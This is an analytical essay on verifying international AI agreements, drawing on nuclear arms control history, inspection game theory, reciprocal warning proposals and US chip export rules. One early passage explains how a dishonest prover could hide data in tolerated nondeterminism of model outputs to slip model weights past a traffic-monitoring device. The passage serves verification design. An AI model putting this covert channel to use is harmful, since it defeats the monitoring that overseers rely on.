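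So far the evidence is a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as much. Specialised hardware would be much faster, and comparable equipment already works at such speeds in other settings. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they say the method still needs empirical validation and that security specialists still need to try to break it.

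They also calculate how much information could still leak out. The largest leak is in the answers that a language model gives to users. Re-running a model does not always reproduce its answers exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest prover could use these to carry hidden information. The estimate is 0.1 bits for each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would leak

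200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to carry out a terabyte in under three days. A terabyte is the size of a large model. The check slows this leak more than two-hundredfold, but the prover could still remove a model it had trained in secret. Engineers would have to make the computations repeat exactly, or nearly so, before the device could do its main job.

The device also has to be the only way for data to leave the building, and somebody must ensure this by physical monitoring. It stops the removal of large results but not the secret computation itself. A prover might need very little capacity to send out a short answer from a forbidden model.

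### Six layers

Since every method has gaps, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using several together. (The first of them wrote the 2023 comparison with nuclear arms control.) Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, covers uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Each of its six layers, if fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own:

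| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted capture data passing between chips and look for conflicts with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
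| Analog sensors | Trusted computers re-run part of the declared work and check that the total fits measurements such as power use | Technical problems remain, and the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Success depends on how well those people lie |
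| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the results |

The six layers should be independent. Even if each one misses a particular violation half the time, all six will miss it only once in 64 cases, or about 1.6% of the time, as long as their failures are unrelated. If they all fail for the same reason, they will miss it half the time, just as a single layer would.

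The real figure would lie somewhere between these. Network taps and analog sensors may both depend on trusted computers for their analysis, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. A small, loyal group of conspirators would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If each of these pairs always failed together, the six layers would work like four independent ones and miss the violation about 6% of the time. That is still much better than a single layer, but people would have to test the paper's claim that the layers are "largely independent" before relying on it.

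Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every difficulty they identified. They also warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that cheats will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. But they can leave an accusation resting on the word of a defector or a foreign spy agency, and the accused government will respond much as Iran did to the laptop documents.

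### What engineers have built

Progress since then has been modest. Harack reported in April 2026 that the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic had run a joint demonstration. The participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data. He thinks they could apply the same approach at scale today. His account gives no figures for speed, cost or resistance to attack, and all the participants wanted the demonstration to succeed. The demonstration may also be older than the six-layer paper, which already cited an OpenMined account of such evaluations from December 2024.

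There has also been some progress on exact repetition. Cankaya and colleagues note that in April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes a leading model's computations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If other developers can do the same, verifiers would need to tolerate fewer differences, and the largest leak in the traffic recorder would shrink.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms that spring and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are also the least mature, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Even methods already in use have mostly been tested without anyone trying to defeat them. Programs that infer a computer's activity from its power and network use have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on owners who disguise their work.

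Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on computations in data centres were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort, assuming political will and a good deal of money.

### What a proof leaves open

Even a perfect system would show only what the covered hardware had computed. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, one where commitments don't help because a secret data centre doesn't send any. A similar system would have missed Iraq's violations before 1991, which were in undeclared buildings.

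The same applies to the period before monitoring starts. A developer could train a model in the year before the treaty and keep a copy, and the verifier would have no commitments from that year to compare with the developer's account. Harack and colleagues add that their method cannot, on its own, verify a computation in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This limitation is growing, since many current AI systems use such tools.

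In the nuclear disputes, governments often challenged whether the evidence was genuine, and a system like this would have made some of those challenges harder to sustain. If both sides had been able to repeat the IAEA's calculation on North Korea's samples, they could have settled whether it contained an error. But North Korea would still have had a building it did not want anyone to enter. The design is more useful for helping a government prove its honesty to a rival than for catching one that is hiding something.

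Finally, a proof of compliance is only as useful as the rule it checks. A model trained just under a compute threshold could provably comply and still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to separate research. States would have to agree on which dangers concern them, and on a measurement that tracks those dangers, before engineers could know what to prove.

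## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

Many sceptics doubt that an AI agreement would give anyone a definite thing to check, though people who want an inspectorate and people who want cryptographic proofs both assume it would. Others think that governments would never allow enough access, that an international body could not keep up with the technology, or that a rival would sign and then cheat. McNamara reported in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) that some experts consider the nuclear analogy an irrelevant distraction from the new rules that AI needs.

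### What an inspector would look for

A laboratory can measure how much uranium-235 a particle contains, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the state the particle came from. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that AI has no equivalent measurement. They compare AI with sarin, a nerve agent that has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and two honest inspectors might disagree.

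A finished model is even harder to classify. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe one that writes a legal brief, drafts a phishing campaign and helps to design proteins, all in one day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that an inspector need not be as capable as the inspected party to verify physical things, but must be to verify capabilities. This is too strong as a general rule, since a beginner at chess can see which of two grandmasters has won. It is more convincing for abilities that a developer is trying to hide.

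Sceptics also stress how easily AI spreads. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats this as the key difference from nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. But nuclear knowledge has spread too. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands, and a network run by its best-known centrifuge scientist later sold the technology to Iran and Libya. Safeguards remained useful because nobody can make a bomb from a centrifuge design without uranium. Model weights are much closer to a finished product. Anyone who copies them still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. An inspectorate could therefore do little once the weights had spread, and would have to do most of its work before or during training.

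Ansari notes that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while chips emit none. But some other physical differences favour the inspector. Chips need electricity to do anything, and a large training run draws megawatts for weeks, whereas plutonium can sit in a shielded safe for decades. Nearly all advanced chips also come from a few factories, and chips can record what they compute.

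*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares two possible nuclear bans. A ban on producing bomb material would apply to a few large, slow plants. A ban on turning the material into weapons would apply to a small, quick activity that could take place on many military bases and pass for conventional explosives testing. Training a leading model is more like producing the material, and using or adapting a finished model is more like making the weapon. The sceptics' objection is therefore much stronger against rules on what people do with models than against rules on large training runs.

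### Dual use and the "dead zone"

Dual use alone cannot explain why AI should be harder to control than nuclear technology, which is also dual-use. In 1955 a senior American official complained that many countries would be able to make large quantities of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". Vaynman and Volpe (2023) quote him in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of 24 weapons technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armies and industry use it. Letting inspectors examine a widely used technology is risky, because they may learn about much more than what they came to inspect.

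| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, satellites: hardly any agreements |

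West Germany's attitude in 1967 shows why states could tolerate nuclear inspections. Its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no risk to the rest of the country's defences. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone" and predict that AI will end up there. Five of their cases fall into it, and the only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. But the prediction goes further than their evidence. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that mainly improve other weapons, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also assume that inspectors would need to see the inner workings of AI systems, but counting chips would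 not require that.

A technology's place in the table can also change. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos and were easy to distinguish from space rockets in satellite images. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, mentions a proposal to deliberately make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Nobody has yet shown how to do this with a general-purpose model.

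Vaynman and Volpe favor rules on how states use AI over rules on what AI they possess. Verifying rules on use requires less access, but other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### When inspections expose too much

Coe and Vaynman attribute failed arms control to a conflict between two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

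Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the state will comply when

20*p* ≥ 30(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 60%.

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the other side. Better inspections reveal more secrets, and by breaking the agreement the other side could use them for a gain of 25*p*. It will therefore keep the agreement only when

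25*p* ≤ 10, which means *p* ≤ 40%.

No value of *p* is both above 60% and below 40%, so no agreement is possible. If engineers redesigned the inspections to give away half as much, the upper limit would rise to 80%, and any value from 60% to 80% would work. If inspections gave away nothing, even a very large temptation to cheat would not prevent an agreement. A gain of 300 from cheating would raise the necessary chance of detection to 94%, which the inspected state could safely allow.

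Coe and Vaynman's main modern example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. By then Iraq had no forbidden weapons left, yet senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it did. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between inspections and Saddam's security, there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, because the United States invaded after inspectors had gained much better access.

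The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence, because the terms of inspection changed during the negotiations. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own plants on those terms. It later proposed intrusive monitoring at only one production site, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its forces. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

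For AI, the size of the conflict depends on what inspectors would learn beyond whether a country is complying. Access to data centres could reveal how fast the country can assemble computing power and which sites serve its army or intelligence services. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where civilian companies own the sites and much about the country is already public. These conditions fit American developers better than Chinese ones, and they will fit both less well as armed forces use the same computers more. A neutral inspectorate could help if neither side's spies can infiltrate it, but the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations teams in Iraq. Methods that try to avoid human inspectors could help more, if engineers can make them work.

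### Daley's feedback loop and reciprocal warning

In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. He describes a loop that might work like this. China gives the United States weekly totals of how much its large data centres compute. American analysts combine these with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. China notices and switches to quarterly totals. Opponents in Congress then say that a forbidden training run could fit between two reports, so the administration asks for detailed logs, which worry China even more. AI speeds this up because it improves the analysis on both sides, and because future systems may extract more from stored data.

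Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' calculations. Opponents of the ban also pointed out, correctly, that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. But nobody knew how practical this was, and people could choose the assumptions that suited them. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

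The loop is plausible, but Daley does not measure how strong it is, and the INF negotiations are a counterexample, because the United States reduced its demands. He thinks governments can slow the loop by letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls "filterability". Both sides should also agree on how to test methods of evasion, so that a demand for more access has to rest on evidence. Scientists from several countries spent two decades on such joint tests before governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban treaty, and Daley accepts that AI would need results much sooner.

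Under the agreement he analyses, which he calls reciprocal warning, the United States and China could each train whatever they liked, but they would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. This should be easier to accept than a limit on AI development, because a state that may train a model openly gains only surprise by hiding it. In the invented example, if the gain from cheating falls from 30 to 10, the necessary chance of detection falls from 60% to 33%. That is below the upper limit of 40%, so an agreement becomes possible without better inspections.

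Warning also has limits. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent will not want to announce its next step, and Daley concedes that his proposal works only if neither side expects this. The training-run size that triggers a declaration would become less meaningful over time, like any compute threshold. Developers can also give a finished model new abilities without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer on each problem. If monitors discover an undeclared run only after somebody has copied the model, the warning comes too late.

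The United States and China took a small step in this direction in September, when they agreed on a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the two sides to then define protocols for critical threats, including uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. But an incident channel is mainly for use after something has gone wrong, while Daley's declarations would arrive before training began.

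### Slow rules and underpaid inspectors

The IAEA and its members took six years to agree on the model text of the Additional Protocol after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so six years would span three to twelve cycles. They contrast this with chemical weapons, which have changed so little that the inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

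They also compare the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, with that of senior engineers at leading AI developers, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source, but on these figures even the best-paid inspector would earn only about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid of these engineers. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years, so it already loses experienced people.

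The pay gap is probably the easier problem. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and 100 AI specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which the large powers could afford. Most of the staff would not need such salaries, because testing models requires an expert in training them but counting chips and checking seals does not. It would be harder to make sure that an inspector who hopes for a job with a developer treats that developer impartially.

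Rules that are slow to change are a more serious problem, and the treaty's drafters could solve only part of it. They could let a technical body update the inspection methods, as with a compute threshold. Methods that check chips, electricity and records should also stay useful for longer than tests of what a model can do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want continuous remote monitoring as the main method, with visits to follow up anomalies. An inspectorate could update such a system without renegotiating the treaty, although the inspected states would want to examine every update.

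McNamara adds that governments control their own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI and governments often lag behind them. This difference is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the OPCW works with private chemical companies and Daley proposes that each government bind its developers through national law.

### Whether a rival would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg believe China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also think China is behind in leading models and chips and would gain from anything that slowed everyone else. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by the same American institute, argues more broadly that China and Russia do not want the stability the United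 States hopes to get from agreements.

Their historical evidence is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and the Soviet record on arms control. Among recent cases, Dodge and Hochberg cite three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters investigation that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the article containing these recent cases.)

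The German case does not show that verification failed. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew of the violations and lacked the will to act. Inspections could not have made those governments act. Coe and Vaynman found in the archives that British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of Germany had worked, and that the British worried about losing sight of German forces as it ended.

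The Soviet record is mixed. The worst violation was a large secret biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union expanded after signing the 1972 convention. That convention had no inspections, whereas the missile treaties with on-site inspections did much better in Baker's review. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits several nuclear and conventional arms treaties with stabilising East-West competition. Dodge and Hochberg also claim that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons the treaties covered, which is hard to reconcile with the thirteen years that inspectors spent at Votkinsk.

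Dodge and Hochberg have a better point about Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Some of that technology, and some of the people the programme trained, ended up in weapons programmes. The same could happen if an agency offered advanced chips in return for inspections, as Belfield proposes, but not under an agreement that shared no technology.

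If a government expects its rival to cheat, it has reason to refuse any agreement without good verification. The objection that China would gain from a general slowdown is also much weaker against reciprocal warning, which doesn't slow anyone. But both governments would still have to want an agreement, and the trend is discouraging. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues count 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

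Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips, cloud access, software and expertise through strict controls by the United States and its allies. This policy has the considerable advantage of not needing China's consent. But it requires the United States to know where the chips are and who is using them, and the smuggling cases Dodge and Hochberg cite suggest that it often does not.

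## Objections from states outside the AI frontier

The United States has begun to require licences for exporting its chips to countries outside the AI frontier, meaning those that host no developer of the most capable models and little of the compute used to train them. The aim is to find out where the chips go. Governments of these countries have faced similar rules on nuclear technology for decades. They make two objections, which diplomats often treat as one.

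States outside the AI frontier may object to inspections on grounds of sovereignty or discrimination. The sovereignty objection is that foreign inspectors have no business in a country's laboratories or data centres, whatever other countries accept. A government that objects to discrimination might admit inspectors if everyone else did, but it refuses duties that stronger states have escaped. Equal duties would answer the complaint about discrimination but would not help a government worried about sovereignty, which wants fewer or less intrusive inspections. It is often hard to tell which objection a government means, because a protest against unfairness sounds better in public than a wish to keep inspectors out.

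### The unequal nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept full safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors check every year that the other members are keeping their promise, but they do not check the five states' commitment on disarmament, which has no deadline.

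The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept IAEA inspections only by "voluntary offer". Each lists some civilian facilities, and the Agency chooses a few to inspect. This arrangement began as a response to complaints of discrimination. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial states feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies while American competitors were exempt. President Lyndon Johnson therefore promised in 1967 to open American facilities too, except those with direct significance for national security. This was a small concession, because it kept the weapons programme closed to inspectors.

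Some of the inequality in inspections follows from the treaty's purpose. Inspecting a Brazilian enrichment plant helps to show that Brazil is not making a bomb. Inspecting an American power station cannot serve that purpose, because the United States already has thousands of warheads. The better complaint is about disarmament. The nuclear powers have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals.

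India called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory, never joined it, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008, largely through American efforts, it obtained an exemption from the export rules that had cut it off from most civilian nuclear trade. Members that had given up weapons could reasonably conclude that India had benefited from refusing to sign.

### Why Brazil and Argentina declined the Additional Protocol

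Brazil gave its reasons in a report that the United Nations (2015) circulated at a conference of the treaty's members. It argued that nobody should use non-proliferation "as a pretext to impose additional obligations" on states that had already given up nuclear weapons. Any new verification duty had to be weighed against what the nuclear powers were doing to disarm. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy was blunter. According to NTI's *Brazil's New Defense Strategy*, it ruled out any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. (Brazil adopted a new strategy in November 2025, through the Government of Brazil's *Decreto nº 12.725, de 18 de novembro de 2025* (2025).)

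Besides these complaints about discrimination, Brazil has enrichment technology to protect. Its navy developed the technology and wants a nuclear-powered submarine, and NTI notes that a Protocol would give inspectors more access to the naval enrichment programme in particular. Brazil has also covered its centrifuges during inspections to hide their design. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can hardly test the one about disarmament because Brazil has never specified how much disarmament would be enough. At the 2010 treaty conference, Brazil could have blocked the text in which members encouraged all states to adopt a Protocol, but it let the text pass.

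Argentina has emphasized disarmament less in its objections. Its main reason for objecting seems to be that it accounts for nuclear material jointly with Brazil and has been reluctant to take on duties that Brazil refuses.

Brazil and Argentina built enrichment plants outside safeguards under military governments that distrusted each other. After both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

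Argentina and Brazil report their nuclear material to ABACC's office in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to plants in Argentina and Argentine inspectors to plants in Brazil. They check books, material, seals and cameras much as the IAEA does. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear authorities and join ABACC only for particular missions. This keeps the permanent staff small and gives each country's specialists first-hand knowledge of the other's plants. A commission with two members from each country supervises the work. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend it or leave.

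Argentina and Brazil are friendly neighbours and might overlook each other's violations, so the IAEA also inspects them, under an agreement with both countries and ABACC, their joint inspection agency. IAEA and ABACC inspectors often work together and share equipment, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. In 2011 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to accept such a regional system, for the time being, in place of an Additional Protocol when they sell enrichment technology.

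ABACC is a weaker substitute for a Protocol than this suggests. Its routine work is at declared sites, and it does not give the IAEA the rights a Protocol would to look for undeclared ones. Close contact between the two countries gives inspectors no right to enter a secret plant, even if, as supporters can plausibly argue, each country would notice one next door.

Other governments that resent the bargain have made different choices about the Additional Protocol. Egypt refuses to adopt one and points to Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa, which built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, is a persistent critic of the nuclear powers, but it brought a Protocol into force in 2002. Indonesia did so in 1999. Some states that accept inspections still object to the way the IAEA evaluates a country as a whole.

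### The American terms for Saudi Arabia

On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require an Additional Protocol. The deal could lead to a uranium enrichment plant in the kingdom, according to the Associated Press's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026). Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

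The two governments wrote their own safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out in place of a Protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could go anywhere on a "covered site" with two hours' notice if they were already there, and with 24 hours' notice otherwise. A Protocol has the same notice periods but applies across the country, while the Saudi terms cover only places where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) points out that the terms exclude uranium mines and some research, and give inspectors no right to follow up evidence of secret work at undeclared sites. Inspectors would therefore have strong powers at an enrichment plant built with American help, but weak powers to find a hidden one.

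Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory" on 18 November. He said that the IAEA would have access to any Saudi site for enrichment or reprocessing, and that the kingdom had agreed to further measures "on a voluntary basis", according to Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA*. The Board then approved the text, diplomats said in Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Saudi Arabia has a seat on the Board until 2027, as Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia elected to IAEA Board of Governors until 2027* reports. Grossi is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. Neither fact makes the approval improper, since the terms do add something to an ordinary comprehensive agreement, but a government that has been treated less generously will notice both.

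The United Arab Emirates received less generous terms. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and it may renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would not make any agreement that risked proliferation. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, told Associated Press that the approach was "revolutionary", which he did not mean as praise.

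The agreement went to Congress for a review of 90 days of continuous session, according to The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Lawmakers had not approved it by mid-November. Trump has said that it depends on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel. He has also written that there will be "no enrichment", although the safeguards text provides for enrichment on covered sites.

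Inspection terms thus depend partly on how much a powerful supplier wants the customer. The same could happen under an AI agreement if each chip-exporting country negotiated inspection terms separately with each buyer.

### Whom the AI rules would bind

A high compute threshold could reverse the nuclear pattern. At the H100 rate assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. The companies that train models on that scale are mostly American and Chinese, so the strongest states would receive most of the inspections. Most other governments would only have to show that they host no such cluster.

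States outside the AI frontier could have lighter duties. The IAEA already suspends most routine inspections for states with very little nuclear material, under a small quantities protocol. Saudi Arabia had one until the end of 2024, when it had nearly finished building a small research reactor. An AI exemption should therefore end automatically once a large data centre is under construction. A low threshold for inspection would give poorer countries much more to object to, because it would bring inspectors to their universities.

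Chip licences already bind these countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule on advanced AI chips in foreign data centres, and it took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) set out the main requirements:

| Destination of the chips | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, for a locally owned company | A licence, decided case by case |
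| The same five countries, for an American-owned company | No licence, but the supplier reports monthly to the US government |
| United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless only pre-approved entities take part |
| A data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than 12 million units of computing power | A licence |

The unit is "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Twelve million units is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips would come close to the European threshold if they ran for a year. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*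 (2026) lists the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Eritrea among the embargoed countries.

The interim rule is already in force but open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies on this scale have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. About 40 countries needed licences for such chips before the five joined them, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The US government can add more countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

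The United States argues that Chinese companies can rent abroad the chips they are barred from buying. The Commerce Department judged that the five countries carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This concern is serious, though the best-known smuggling cases involve South-East Asia rather than Brazil. The United States has also approved some chip sales to China, and in 2025 it agreed to large sales to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia with strict reporting, as Mondaq (2026) describes. A Brazilian company waiting for a licence may find it hard to see a consistent rule behind these decisions.

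Brazilians have made both objections. Exame reports that ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology companies, complained of unequal competition with American subsidiaries, and that the government set up a task force to measure the effects. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026) accepts that the American security concern is serious but argues that the rule makes Brazil's technology policy depend on a foreign power. According to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), the US government will weigh the quality of Brazil's export controls when it considers a licence, and it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

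Lawyers see a further extension of American authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously told companies that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. Now a data centre outside the United States may need American permission to change how it uses chips it already has. If the data centre will not give its supplier enough information about its customers, the supplier has to assume a forbidden use. In effect this is a verification system, with declarations, regular reports and a penalty for withholding information, but one government runs it and the countries concerned have no seat on any board.

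An earlier American plan would have reached much further. The "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted the world into three groups and put India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates in the middle one, which had national limits on chips, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The usual limit was the equivalent of nearly 50,000 H100s through 2027, while eighteen places, such as Germany and Japan, had no limit, as Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reported. The United States never enforced the diffusion rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

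### Eighteen days without the models

Access to finished models can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

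Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the problem minor. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable 5 became generally available to customers again, but Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

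The order distinguished between users by nationality, but American customers lost access to the models too. Even in Britain, a close US ally, AI minister Kanishka Narayan raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

### What governments have asked for

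Governments outside the frontier have mostly asked for access and a say in the rules. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data are scarcest. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Neither Modi's speech nor the Kigali proposal was mainly an objection to inspectors.

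In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for respect for each country's right to regulate. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told their summit that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. But the members are in very different situations. Brazil is one of the five countries on the November list, India is not on it and is building its own models, and China is the rule's main target.

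China is also one of the leading states. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and unilateral coercion. This position helps China's case against American export controls and appeals to countries that want chips. But under any high threshold, Chinese developers would be among the first to be inspected, and a commitment to equal rights does not show that China would admit the inspectors.

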